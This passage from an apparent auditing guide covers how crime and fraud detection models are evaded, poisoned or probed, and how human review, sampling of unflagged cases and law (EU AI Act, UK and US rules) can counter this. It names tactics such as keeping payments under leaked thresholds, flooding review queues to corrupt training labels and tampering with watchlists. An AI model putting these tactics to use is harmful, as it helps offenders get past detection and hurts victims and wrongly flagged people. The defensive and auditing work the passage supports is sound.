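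Their argument is weaker for crime detection than for credit scoring. A ship's crew can falsify its position directly, and a card thief supplies most of the payment details himself. Serious offenders also have more to gain from studying a system than a loan applicant does. But the case for secrecy is weaker too, because they can pay insiders or probe the system. A researcher or a wrongly suspected person is less likely to do either, so secrecy may be better at keeping out people who would find errors than at keeping out gangs.

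van den Boom, in *The right to game AI-systems*, goes further and defends gaming as a legitimate way to contest decisions in insurance, health and welfare. That may be reasonable for someone whom a benefits system has wrongly flagged, but it doesn't help a card thief's case.

Whether to publish is a separate decision for each fact. The table applies Cofone and Strandburg's conditions to a typical system.

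| Fact | Publish? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, legal basis and how to complain | Yes | Offenders can't use it to pass as ordinary |
| Broad kinds of data and how long the operator keeps them | Usually | Knowing that a bank uses a cardholder's history doesn't reveal that history |
| Overall recall, precision and error rates for different groups of people | Usually | The public can judge the system without learning which disguise works |
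| Features with the most weight | Only if they are costly to fake | A cheap one tells offenders what to change |
| Exact thresholds, watchlist entries, keys and unrepaired weaknesses | No, but show them to an independent auditor | Offenders could use them at once |

Gmail's scrambling defence divides the information another way. Outsiders can examine the method, but the key is secret. If the key leaks, Google can train a new version of the model with a different one. A bank that relies on keeping its whole design secret would find a leak much harder to repair.

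### Where to start

A small organisation, such as a travel agency or a local police force, often buys its detection system and can't retrain the model. It should start with ordinary security and remove access that staff don't need. Next, it should independently check its most expensive or harmful decisions. A travel agency, for example, could call the cardholder on a number from an earlier, undisputed booking before issuing a costly ticket. After that, the organisation can limit repeated attempts and review a small random sample of cases. It should also ask the vendor when the system was last tested against attacks, who carried them out, and what they knew about the defence. Buying a specialised AI defence before taking these steps would probably waste money.

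A large bank or platform that trains its own models should begin with the same access controls, because an insider who can change labels or copy the model can undermine its other defences. It should then run the tests its fraud investigators designed and give less weight to features that are easy to fake. If missing a crime would be very serious, it should pay for an independent source of data before a second model. It should then use adversarial training for changes that still get through. Once the system is finished, the organisation should hire outsiders to attack it with full knowledge of its defences, using current AI agents as well as their own methods. If adversarial training doesn't improve recall on changes the model hasn't trained on, or creates more false alerts than reviewers can handle, the organisation should drop it and spend the money on better data.

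## Using human judgement as a safeguard

Organisations often present human review of alerts as the answer to any weakness in the model, so an auditor needs to know which weaknesses a reviewer can make up for.

### What people can add

The best argument for human review is that people and models make different mistakes. A Flock camera reportedly failed to classify the patterned Toyota as a car, but anyone looking at the picture would have recognized it as one. When both check an image, an adversary needs a disguise that works on both, and a change that lowers a model's score may look absurd to a person.

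A reviewer also knows things that aren't in the data. If forty customers of one branch make large withdrawals on the same day, a model may flag them all, but an employee may know that a local builder has just asked for deposits on a new estate. A reviewer who doesn't know the reason can look for evidence that the adversary didn't supply, for example by phoning the cardholder or asking a courier company who signed for a parcel.

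People can also notice that a record is too neat. Real delivery notes have crossings-out and odd times on them. If every note from one haulier shows a signature at exactly nine o'clock, an investigator who has handled real notes may well be suspicious. A classifier may still score the firm as ordinary because nothing about it resembles a past crime. This skill is hard to measure, and a careful forger can add a few crossings-out to make the notes look real.

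### The cases a reviewer never sees

All these abilities depend on the case reaching a reviewer. Someone who sees only alerts can correct false accusations but cannot catch a successful evasion, because the evaded case never arrives. If *r* is the model's recall and *h* is the share of true alerts that reviewers confirm, then

overall recall = *r* × *h*.

Since *h* can't exceed 1, reviewing alerts can lower recall but not raise it. In the earlier example of a million payments, suppose reviewers confirm 95% of the true alerts and wrongly act on 2% of the false ones (both figures are invented).

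| | Before evasion | After evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit payments the model flags | 900 | 600 |
| Illicit payments reviewers confirm | 855 | 570 |
| Honest payments wrongly blocked | 200 | 200 |
| Share of blocked payments that are illicit | 81% | 74% |
| Illicit payments reviewers wrongly clear | 45 | 30 |
| Illicit payments the model never flags | 100 | 400 |

The reviewers spare about 9,800 honest customers a blocked payment, but they do nothing to stop evasion. With evasion, the total number of illicit payments that get through rises from 145 to 430, even though the number the reviewers clear by mistake falls from 45 to 30.

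A facial recognition trial at London railway stations shows how little an operator can learn from alerts alone. The campaign group Big Brother Watch reports in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) that British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces and got one false alert and no correct ones. The officers reviewing alerts could not tell whether nobody on the watchlist had come through or the cameras had missed people who did. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics*, which is guidance for British police, says a force can measure missed matches only with a test watchlist of known people, such as its own staff.

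People outside the review queue can still catch an evader if the organisation gives them a way to report suspicions. A patrol officer may notice a false plate, or a cashier may doubt a customer's story. The organisation can also inspect some of the cases that the model did not flag.

### Automation bias and the easy answer

Reviewers also make mistakes with the cases they do see. They can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. The first is that people mostly can't do what the policies ask. They defer to bad advice, and when they overrule an algorithm they often make the decision worse. Training helps only to a limited extent. The second flaw is that promising oversight makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm and lets agencies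 and vendors avoid responsibility when it does harm.

Ordinary working conditions add to the problem. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green on reviewers who have many cases to get through on a tight schedule. They have another reason to hurry if their manager counts how many alerts they clear per hour.

Whether reviewers tend to wrongly dismiss alerts or wrongly accept them depends on how often the alerts are right. In the bank example, about 92% of alerts are false, so a tired reviewer who dismissed every alert would be right about 92% of the time. A thief who triggers an alert therefore still has a good chance that someone will approve the payment. By contrast, the UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 live face recognition alerts at London's Metropolitan Police in 2024–25 were true,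 so an officer who accepted every alert would be right 99.5% of the time. An insider who has put an innocent person's picture on the watchlist can therefore expect an officer to believe the match.

An alert may also influence an officer before he has looked at anyone. Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion* summarises research by Fussey, Davies and Innes, who argue that officers act as intermediaries for a suspicion that began outside their own judgement. The officer starts from a suggestion that a person is wanted and looks for reasons to agree or disagree, whereas without the alert he would first have to notice something about the person himself.

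### Officers reviewing face recognition alerts in London

Fussey and Murray's (2019) *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* is an unusually close study of such reviews, though it is now several years old. The Metropolitan Police ran ten trials of live face recognition between 2016 and 2019. The report describes the last six, which researchers from the University of Essex watched from the control room and the street.

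| What happened | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Officers rejected the match | 16 |
| Officers accepted it but lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the wrong person | 14 |
| Officers stopped the right person | 8 |
| Total | 42 |

Officers accepted the first seven alerts they could act on, and six of those were wrong. They first rejected an alert midway through the third trial, when the software matched a passer-by to a picture of a much older woman. From then on they rejected 16 of 35 alerts and found the right person in 7 of their 15 stops. Practice may explain the improvement, though the watchlists and equipment also changed.

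Senior officers told everyone at the briefings never to treat an alert as proof, but in two of the early briefings officers also heard that the system was "100% effective" at spotting people on the list or "very accurate". People walked out of sight within moments, so the control room sometimes radioed a description to the patrol while still deciding whether the match was credible. Every time it did, the patrol tried to stop the person. At the last trial, officers in the van decided to intervene whenever they disagreed. Fussey and Murray call this pattern a "presumption to intervene".

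The same records contain evidence against trusting the reviewers' doubts. Officers in the van rejected two of the eight correct matches. Both people were stopped anyway, one because a colleague had already left to make the stop and the other because a street team with a handheld device acted on the alert, and both turned out to be on the watchlist. Nobody checked the identities of the 16 people who walked on after their matches were rejected, so the true number of wrong rejections could be higher.

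A stricter threshold would have done more than the reviewers did. Scores are available for 37 alerts from four of the trials. Six of the nine alerts that scored 0.60 or more were correct, compared with two of the 28 that scored lower. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology gives 0.6 as the threshold for the Met's recent results, but the software has changed since 2019, so that score may not mean the same thing now. South West Londoner reports that the false share of alerts fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. A higher threshold and better software probably explain most of that fall.

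### What the newer figures show about reviewers

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) says that live facial recognition led to 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025. Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) reports that the force scanned more than 3 million faces in that time and had ten false alerts, and that officers recognised all ten as wrong and made no arrests from them. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* adds that officers did not stop anyone in four of the ten cases, so they may have recognised some of the other errors only after a stop.

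These are good results for the system as a whole, but an auditor can learn little from them about the reviewers, who had only ten mistakes to correct. With no arrests in ten cases, the chance that a false alert leads to an arrest could still be as high as 26% at the usual confidence level. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were black. Even if half of everyone scanned had been black, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten only about one time in 18. That is reason enough for a force to look at who its remaining errors affect.

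Counting only arrests also misses the harm done to people who are stopped but not arrested. The Met's system wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker who campaigns against knife crime, as he came home from a volunteer shift in Croydon. Computer Weekly reports that officers held him for almost 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents. It dates the stop to February 2025, while Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* puts it in 2024. The High Court rejected a legal challenge by Thompson and Big Brother Watch in April 2026. Whether or not the stop was lawful, the human review failed, because the officers kept asking for more evidence after seeing documents that were better evidence than the alert.

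Other recent trials report few errors. A six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon scanned 470,000 faces, led to 173 arrests and produced one false alert, but Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* notes that the Met has not released the full evaluation. In Essex, 22 deployments produced 173 alerts, 143 interventions and 57 arrests, with no false positives, according to ID Tech Wire's *Essex Police reports 57 arrests after live facial recognition evaluation* (2026). Officers did not intervene on the other 30 alerts. If none of these was false, either officers had a good reason not to approach those people or they missed some wanted people at the review stage, and an auditor should ask which. Essex Police had earlier paused deployments because of possible bias and revised its procedures, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight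 live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*.

The College of Policing's *Terminology* uses "application accuracy" to mean the combined performance of the software and the person who reviews its output. A force should publish that figure alongside separate figures for the software and the reviewer. Otherwise, very accurate software can keep the combined figure high even when the reviewer is careless, and the force may not notice until somebody tampers with the watchlist.

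### Comparing faces and recognising fakes

Policing Insight notes that human observers make far more mistakes than algorithms at the same face-matching tasks. Trained face examiners do better than other people. In a 2018 test by NIST scientists and academic researchers, they compared difficult pairs of photographs and did about as well as the best algorithm of the time. Combining one examiner's rating with that algorithm's score gave more accurate results than combining two examiners' ratings.

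The test supports human review under conditions that few control rooms can provide. The examiners had up to three months and their usual tools, and they rated each pair without seeing the algorithm's score. Their mistakes were therefore partly independent of the algorithm's, which is why combining their ratings with its scores worked. An officer who sees the algorithm's match first and has ten seconds to confirm it does not give an independent opinion.

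People are even worse at spotting AI-generated faces. In a 2022 experiment, Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid asked 315 people to sort real photographs from AI-generated ones, and they were right 48% of the time. A second group, given some training and feedback on each answer, reached 59%. Image generators have improved since then, so today's reviewers may do worse. The cybersecurity professionals who judged generated threat reports did no better than guessing either. A reviewer should therefore check where a picture came from before judging whether it looks real.

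### Arrests after unchecked matches

The most serious known failures come from a different use of face recognition. Investigators search a large database for faces that resemble a picture of an unknown offender, rather than watching a crowd for people on a list. The software picks candidates because they look like the offender, and it returns them even when the offender isn't in the database. An officer who compares the two pictures and agrees that they look alike has confirmed only the resemblance the software had already found.

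Green discusses a wrongful arrest of this kind in Detroit, where police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches. Software had matched his driving licence photograph to a blurred still from a shop's camera. The police sought a second opinion from a security contractor, who picked Williams out from a set of photographs. But she hadn't witnessed the theft and had seen only the same footage, so her identification and the software's match both relied on the same poor images.

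Such cases have continued. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, counts at least three reports within a year of people in the United States who spent months in jail because of a wrong match. His article is an opinion piece against the practice, and nobody knows how many matches led to correct arrests. But somebody has to check whether the suspect was elsewhere, because a single phone record or work rota might have prevented months in jail.

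Some agencies appear to discourage that search. Laperruque quotes a Chicago police training slide that advised officers, "Do not let the software become exculpatory evidence." He also describes an app that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses to scan faces in the street. According to a senior member of Congress, ICE officials said that an officer may disregard a birth certificate if the app identifies its holder as a foreigner. If this account is right, the reviewer can no longer overrule the app and so does not act as a safeguard.

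### The Border Patrol's scoring of journeys

The US Border Patrol has gone further by looking for suspicious journeys. The Associated Press investigation *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) describes a network of plate readers, some hidden in traffic barrels, that covers millions of drivers. An algorithm flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. Agents can inspect the flagged journeys and ask local police to stop a car. The local officer then finds a traffic offence to justify the stop, so the driver doesn't learn the real reason. Officers call these "whisper" or "wall" stops.

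Alek Schott's case shows human judgement in practice. In 2022 he drove from Houston to a town near the Mexican border, stayed overnight, met a colleague and went with her to a business meeting. Sheriff's deputies stopped him at the Border Patrol's request, held him for more than an hour and searched his car. They found nothing. One deputy, Joel Babb, remarked after the search that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". He later testified that Texas traffic law offers "thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for".

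In February 2025 a police officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, who was driving parcels to the border for a small haulage firm. The officer said he stopped him for driving 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. A search found thousands of dollars in cash but no contraband, and the officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering. His employer said the cash came from customers who normally pay that way. Prosecutors brought no charges, and the firm's owner estimates he spent $20,000 on legal fees. Cash in a delivery truck has several innocent explanations, but an officer who has just heard that the truck may carry contraband is less likely to think of them.

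It is unclear how often the flags are right. A former agent in California told Tau and Burke that he found contraband in 85% of cases once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official from another area knew of no seizure based on plate patterns alone. Babb's remark suggests a success rate nearer 10%, though he may have meant his searches in general. Only a count of all the stops that began with a flag, including those where officers found nothing, could settle this. The programme's secrecy makes that count hard to get. Former officials said the agency tried to keep any mention of the plate readers out of police reports and court documents.

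Laperruque calls this "synthetic suspicion", meaning that a machine's output replaces the evidence and human judgement that would normally justify a stop. OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025) reports that US Senator Ed Markey wrote to the agency that such practices "erode fundamental individual rights". The agency replies that strict policies, federal law and the constitution govern its use of plate readers. One former official described the programme as a more sophisticated version of the hunches agents have always followed.

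Agents do look at the flagged journeys, so the comparison with hunches is partly fair, but an agent can explain a hunch in court, where a lawyer can question it. In a whisper stop, the agent who has the journey data hasn't met the driver, and the deputy who questions the driver may know almost nothing about the data, so neither reviews the whole case. Roadside questioning also won't reach a smuggler whose journeys look ordinary, because the system doesn't flag him.

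### Time per alert

Reviewers are worth having because they can make outside checks, and those checks take time. At five minutes each, the 10,890 alerts in the bank example take 54,450 minutes, or about 908 hours, which is about an hour for each true alert. If the million payments represent one month, and each reviewer can spend 120 hours a month on alerts, the bank needs eight reviewers.

If an adversary triggers 10,000 bogus alerts in the same month, the queue grows to 20,890 and the same staff time allows only about 2.6 minutes per alert. The damage may be worse than the halved time suggests. If a call to the cardholder takes four minutes, reviewers can no longer make one for every alert, and for the rest they can only recheck the data the model already scored.

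If the bank instead kept to five minutes per alert, it would need about 1,741 hours of work, or 15 reviewers. If it couldn't find that many and reviewed alerts in random order, it would get through just over half of the queue and reach about 469 of the 900 true alerts. Grouping similar alerts can save time, as it can with false tips.

Hurried reviews can also harm the next version of the model. If time pressure raises the share of illicit payments that reviewers wrongly clear from 5% to 20%, they clear 180 out of 900 instead of 45. Unless cardholders complain, these errors go into the training data, so an adversary who floods the review queue can poison that data without editing any labels.

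### Designing the review

The first change is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the score. Green discusses this as a way to reduce deference. An officer comparing two photographs would enter "same", "different" or "can't tell", and only then learn how closely the software matched them. The officer would still know that the software had raised an alert, so the queue should include some pairs that scored below the alert threshold, to make "different" a normal answer. Recording a judgement first takes a few extra seconds, which may be too long when looking for a face in a crowd, but not when reviewing a bank transfer or an arrest that can wait until the next day.

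Next, the organisation should require corroboration from outside the system before it takes serious action against someone, and it helps to write down in advance what would count. For a face match, this might be a fingerprint or a record of where the suspect was at the time, but not another person's view of the same photograph. The organisation also needs to specify what clears someone, since Thompson produced several documents and officers still held him. According to Computer Weekly, Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li argued in September 2025 that an alert alone doesn't amount to the reasonable suspicion that British police need to detain a person. On this view, someone whom an officer approaches after an alert may decline to answer the officer's questions.

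Planted test cases show whether reviewers are paying attention. On the Met's figures, only about one alert in 208 is false, so officers rarely practise spotting errors and managers rarely have a chance to notice carelessness. Adding one mismatched pair of photographs for every ten real alerts would give both more opportunities. Staff should know that tests occur but not which cases are tests, and nobody should stop a passer-by because of one.

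Planting test cases before the model scores them also separates the model's failures from the reviewers'. In an invented example, a bank creates 200 illicit-looking payments between its own accounts, using disguises its investigators have seen. The model flags 120 and reviewers confirm 108 of those. The model's recall is therefore 60%, the reviewers' recall on the payments they saw is 90%, and the combined recall is 54%. Of the 92 payments that got through, the model missed 80, so better training for reviewers could recover at most 12. The bank must remove the test payments from its data before it next retrains the model.

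Reviewers also need the power to overrule the system in either direction, without having to justify a rejection more fully than an acceptance. In London, intervening became the default when officers disagreed. A force could reverse that default for minor offences and keep it for someone who poses an immediate danger. Fussey, Murray and Amy Stevens told a parliamentary committee in 2021 that forces should monitor how often, and in what circumstances, people overrule the system. Forces also need to compare that rate with the share of alerts that are wrong. An overrule rate of 1% would be unremarkable at the Met, but at the bank in the example it would mean reviewers were blocking thousands of honest customers.

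Finally, the organisation should set a minimum time for each review and decide what to do when there are too many cases to give each one that much time. Reviewers can take the most harmful cases first and record the rest as unreviewed. This looks worse in a monthly report than a cleared queue, but it gives managers accurate information and protects the quality of the labels.

Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show evidence that its form of human oversight works and win public approval for its reasons. Most agencies would find this inconvenient, but a trial with planted cases is cheap compared with a camera network or a wrongful arrest. If the trial shows that reviewers can't catch the system's mistakes in the time they have, the agency should raise the alert threshold or limit what officers may do in response to an alert.

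## Watching for manipulation in use and deciding whether to rely on the system

Offenders can learn to evade a system after it has passed its tests, so somebody has to keep measuring its performance while it is in use. This is difficult because most signs of manipulation can also have ordinary causes.

### Signs of manipulation and their innocent explanations

| Sign | What an adversary may be doing | Innocent explanation | How to tell them apart |
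|---|---|---|---|
| Payments gather just below a threshold | Staying under a limit that has leaked | Prices such as £4,995, or a limit in a banking app | Change the threshold quietly and see whether the cluster moves |
| Alerts fall but reported crime doesn't | Evasion | A software update, or a shop sending its data in a new format | Rescore a fixed set of old cases |
| A burst of similar records | Flooding or poisoning | Payday, a public event, a file sent twice | See whether the records share a device or supplier, and contact some of the senders |
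| Repeated near-identical attempts | Probing | A shopper retrying a declined card | See whether the attempts change one detail at a time or use many cards |

The Danish study of smurfing compared payments before and after the bank removed a threshold. A bank can deliberately run a similar comparison. If it raises a secret threshold from £5,000 to £6,000 and a cluster of payments just below it moves up too, shop prices can't be the cause. If the cluster doesn't move, the result is less conclusive, because launderers may be using old information.

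The total number of alerts is not sensitive enough to show the second sign. In the example of a million payments, evasion barely changed the total, but the number of alerts that reviewers confirmed fell by a third. The analyst should compare confirmed alerts with complaints about payments made in the same period, because the complaints received in June are mostly about payments made in May or earlier.

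A model's performance can also drop without an attack. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the example of a hospital that upgrades its X-ray machine, so that new images differ from those the model was trained on. A new road camera could affect a plate reader in the same way. With a dated log of every change to software, thresholds and data sources, the analyst can check whether the trouble began on the day of a change. The analyst can also rerun the fixed set of old cases. If the system still catches as many of those as before, its software probably hasn't got worse, and the analyst should look for a change in the incoming data.

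Watching many measures produces false warnings. If a bank checks 20 of them every day, and each gives a warning by chance on one day in 100, it will get about 73 false warnings a year. Staff should therefore do a quick check before declaring an attack. Related signs that appear close together, such as a run of near-identical attempts followed by a fall in confirmed alerts, deserve more attention.

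### Sampling the payments that nobody flagged

The direct way to find missed crimes is to review some of the payments the model did not flag. At 90% recall, the model in the example leaves 989,110 payments unflagged, of which 100 are illicit, or about 1 in 9,900. At 60% recall, 400 of the 989,410 unflagged payments are illicit, or about 1 in 2,500.

A random sample of 5,000 unflagged payments would contain an average of 0.5 illicit ones at 90% recall and 2 at 60%, but chance variation makes the two recall levels hard to tell apart. At 60% recall, about 13% of samples would contain no illicit payments. If the bank treated two or more illicit payments in a sample as a warning, it would miss the fall in recall 40% of the time and raise a false warning in about 9% of normal months.

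A sample of 25,000 would contain about 2.5 illicit payments before the fall and 10 after it. A warning triggered by six or more would detect the fall about 94% of the time and give a false warning about 4% of the time. But at five minutes per payment, reviewing the sample would take 2,083 hours, more than twice as long as reviewing all the month's alerts. These figures also assume that reviewers recognise every illicit payment they see, which is optimistic for money laundering.

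The bank can learn more from 5,000 reviews by concentrating them where missed illicit payments are more likely. Suppose that 50,000 unflagged payments went to newly opened accounts, and that they include half of the illicit payments the model missed. A random 5,000 of these would contain about 5 illicit payments at 90% recall and 20 at 60%, and chance would rarely hide that difference. Because the bank reviewed a tenth of the group, each illicit payment it finds represents ten in the group. However, if offenders stop using new accounts, the count can stay low while recall falls, so the bank should still draw part of the sample at random from all unflagged payments.

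The table compares both samples with two other methods. One uses planted payments, as in the earlier test with 200. The other counts cardholders' complaints, again assuming that cardholders dispute 30% of missed frauds within two weeks and, for simplicity, that all the illicit payments are card frauds.

| Method | What the bank counts | At 90% recall | At 60% recall | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
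| Random sample of 5,000 | Illicit payments found | 0.5 | 2 | Most changes in recall |
| Risk-based sample of 5,000 | Illicit payments found | 5 | 20 | Offenders outside the chosen group |
| 200 planted payments | Payments the model passes | 20 | 80 | Disguises that the testers didn't think of |
| Complaints within two weeks | Complaints about unflagged payments | 30 | 120 | Crimes that no victim reports |

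For card fraud, complaints are the best of these because the bank receives them anyway and they cover tricks that nobody there has imagined. For money laundering, the bank has to rely mainly on planted cases and risk-based samples.

### Responding to a suspected attack

Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018) observed in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* that developers did not build machine learning systems with later investigation in mind. They recommended logging, warnings of attacks, and written plans for response and recovery. An organisation needs all of these in place before an incident, because it can't go back and log earlier scores.

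Suppose a bank discovers on 1 June that a vendor has been supplying false fraud labels since 1 March. The bank retrained its model on 1 April and 1 May.

An agency that suspects manipulation first copies the current model, the training data, the thresholds and the logs, and records a hash of each copy, because later steps will overwrite some of this evidence. It should delay this only to deal with an immediate danger to someone, such as when a patrol is on its way to arrest a person because of a false alert.

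To isolate the source, the bank then stops accepting labels from that vendor and suspends any accounts that could have altered them. It keeps accepting data from other suppliers so that it can still track current fraud.

Next the bank returns to the last model it trained before 1 March, because the April and May models both learned from false labels. The earlier model's training data doesn't include the newest frauds, so the bank may have to lower the alert threshold for a while and accept more false alerts. Returning to an earlier model does little against evasion, because the old model probably has the same weak spot, so people have to check the kind of payment that offenders are exploiting until the bank has a better defence.

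The bank also has to re-examine past decisions. At a million payments a month, the two corrupted models scored about two million. The bank can rescore these with the clean model and send reviewers only the payments on which the models disagree. If they disagree on 0.2%, reviewers have 4,000 cases, or about 333 hours of work. They should look for honest customers the bank blocked as well as frauds it let through. A police force would start with people in custody, then move to searches, stops and alerts it had passed to other forces.

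Finally, the bank tells those affected, including customers it wrongly blocked and other organisations that use the same vendor. Unauthorised alteration of personal data is a data breach under UK and EU data protection law, and the organisation must report it to the regulator, normally within 72 hours, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. But British and American laws against tipping off generally prevent the bank from telling customers that it has reported them for suspected laundering, even if it later finds that the alert was false.

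### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act addresses manipulation directly, but its main duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk and haven't started yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amending law, published on EUR-Lex in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for certain uses, including policing. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) links the postponement to delays in technical standards and a need for more guidance.

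A system already in service on that date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. However, suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A police force that introduces a system in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before these duties apply.

The European Commission's *Article 15* will require developers to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and inputs designed to mislead a model. They must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions and limit feedback loops if the system keeps learning in use. The article requires an "appropriate" level of robustness but sets no minimum recall under attack, so an auditor still has to ask for test results.

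The European Commission's *Article 14* covers human oversight. Developers must enable reviewers to notice unexpected performance, stay aware of automation bias, overrule an output and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, which includes live face recognition, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. However, this requirement doesn't apply to police, border, migration or asylum uses where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. An auditor should check national law before assuming that two officers will look at every match.

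The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out duties for organisations that use high-risk systems. They must monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and report serious incidents to the supplier and the authorities. Police don't have to include sensitive operational data in these reports. Organisations must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, which may be too short for laundering discovered a year later. When police search recorded images for a suspect, they generally need authorisation from a court or similar authority within 48 hours, and they can't base a decision that harms someone's legal position on the match alone.

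Many of the systems in earlier examples fall outside these duties. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* classes software that flags people as potential extremists from their posts as high-risk, and also software that police use to check whether a picture or document is genuine. It does not count plate readers that look for particular vehicles, or forecasts of crime locations that don't profile individuals, as high-risk. Laundering detection that looks only at transactions is also excluded, but a system that assesses the account holder's personal characteristics is high-risk. The entry on credit scoring excludes financial fraud detection, as the text in Statewatch's *Annex I* confirms.

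A tool that picks out suspicious journeys does more than identify a vehicle, so it might count as profiling drivers. The Commission published draft guidelines on these boundaries in May 2026 and must issue final ones by August 2027. Until then, a bank or police force shouldn't assume that the law will require its supplier to test for manipulation, but it can make testing a condition of the contract.

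### Rules in the United Kingdom and the United States

The UK has no general AI law of this kind, and police there work mainly under human rights, equality and data protection law. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court accepted that a vendor might have commercial reasons for withholding details, but the force still had a duty to check. The same reasoning could make it hard for a force to defend using a system it had never tested for manipulation, although the court didn't decide that point.

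The Data Protection Act 2018 also requires police to log when someone consults, alters or erases personal data in an automated system. These logs can help catch an insider who has edited a watchlist, provided the insider can't edit the logs too.

The United States has no comparable federal statute, and rules vary between states and cities. A White House memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, gave federal agencies a year to introduce testing, monitoring and human oversight for "high-impact" AI, and to stop using systems that fell short unless they obtained a waiver. The memorandum doesn't bind state or local police. An administration can replace it more easily than Congress can change a law, so an auditor should check that it is still current. Constitutional limits on searches and stops apply to all police, whatever software they use.

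### What the defence should receive

A defendant can't challenge a manipulated record without knowing that it played a part in the case. In England and Wales, the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 requires prosecutors to disclose material that might reasonably weaken their case or help the accused. In the United States, the Supreme Court's decision in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) requires them to hand over important evidence that favours the accused. Both rules are older than AI-based detection, but they would probably cover a report that someone had tampered with a watchlist that led to an arrest.

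American courts have begun to apply such principles to software. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court held that a robbery defendant was entitled to details of the face recognition search that had led police to him, including the software's error rates. Such a ruling helps only people who know there was a search, unlike the drivers in the Border Patrol's "whisper" stops, who did not know why the police had chosen them.

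A useful case file would contain the original image or record, the model version, the score and threshold, any other candidates the software returned, and the reviewer's reasons. It should also mention any known incident that affected the data at the time. If publishing a threshold would help offenders, a court may be able to restrict who sees it, for example by letting a defence expert examine the system in confidence.

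### Liability for tampering and permission to test

Prosecutors seldom need a special law against misleading a model, because the offender has usually committed some other offence. For example, using a stolen card is fraud however the thief disguises the payment. It is harder to say whether manipulating a model is itself a computer crime.

In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) examined how the main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to evasion and poisoning. They imagined a paid image recognition service with typical terms of use. They concluded that evasion probably wouldn't break the law, because the user gets past no technical barrier and damages no data, but that poisoning probably would, because it impairs the system. In the 2018 paper, Siva Kumar and colleagues had been less sure about evasion.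 They suggested that prosecutors could treat an altered cheque image that misled a bank's software as code that caused damage.

It was less clear whether copying a model through repeated queries broke the Act, because American courts disagreed about whether misusing permitted access did. The Supreme Court settled most of this in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which concerned a police officer who looked up a number plate for money. It held that this part of the Act covers people who enter areas of a computer that are off limits to them, but not those who use permitted access for an improper purpose. Siva Kumar and colleagues had predicted this narrower reading. A corrupt officer may still break other laws, but a force can't count on the Act to deter its own staff from misusing their access. The court left open whether a contract alone can make part of a system off limits.

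It is less clear who pays when a manipulated system harms someone. In 2018, Siva Kumar and colleagues noted that courts had no industry standard for judging whether a developer had been negligent. They added that a product might combine free software, a university's model and a commercial cloud service, making it hard to trace a fault to one supplier. The EU has since extended its product liability rules to software sold after 9 December 2026. Those rules mainly cover injury and damaged property, so they would seldom help someone police had wrongly stopped.

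Security testers can break the same laws as offenders. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is an offence to knowingly gain unauthorised access to a computer's programs or data. A tester therefore needs written permission from the operator and anyone else whose systems the test will involve, such as the vendor or a cloud company. The permission should specify the systems, the dates, the changes the tester may make, and who can stop the test. It can't authorise other offences, such as driving on a public road with a false plate.

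Vendors sometimes forbid testing in their terms of service. Siva Kumar and colleagues argue that this deters honest researchers far more than criminals, who ignore the terms. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing. Buyers are in a better position than outside researchers because they can make the right to test a condition of signing.

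### Questions to answer before relying on a system

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist is enough only if each answer comes with evidence that someone else can verify. The checklist's questions apply to the whole detection system.

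| Question | Acceptable answer | Answer that should stop deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Who can alter each input? | A dated list that includes insiders and suppliers | "Outsiders can't get in", with no list |
| What is recall when offenders disguise their cases? | A figure, the number of cases, and what the testers could change | Overall accuracy only |
| How many innocent people will it flag? | An estimate based on how rare the crime really is | More alerts than staff can properly review |
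| Do reviewers catch its mistakes? | Results from planted cases under normal time pressure | Officers may arrest someone on an alert alone |
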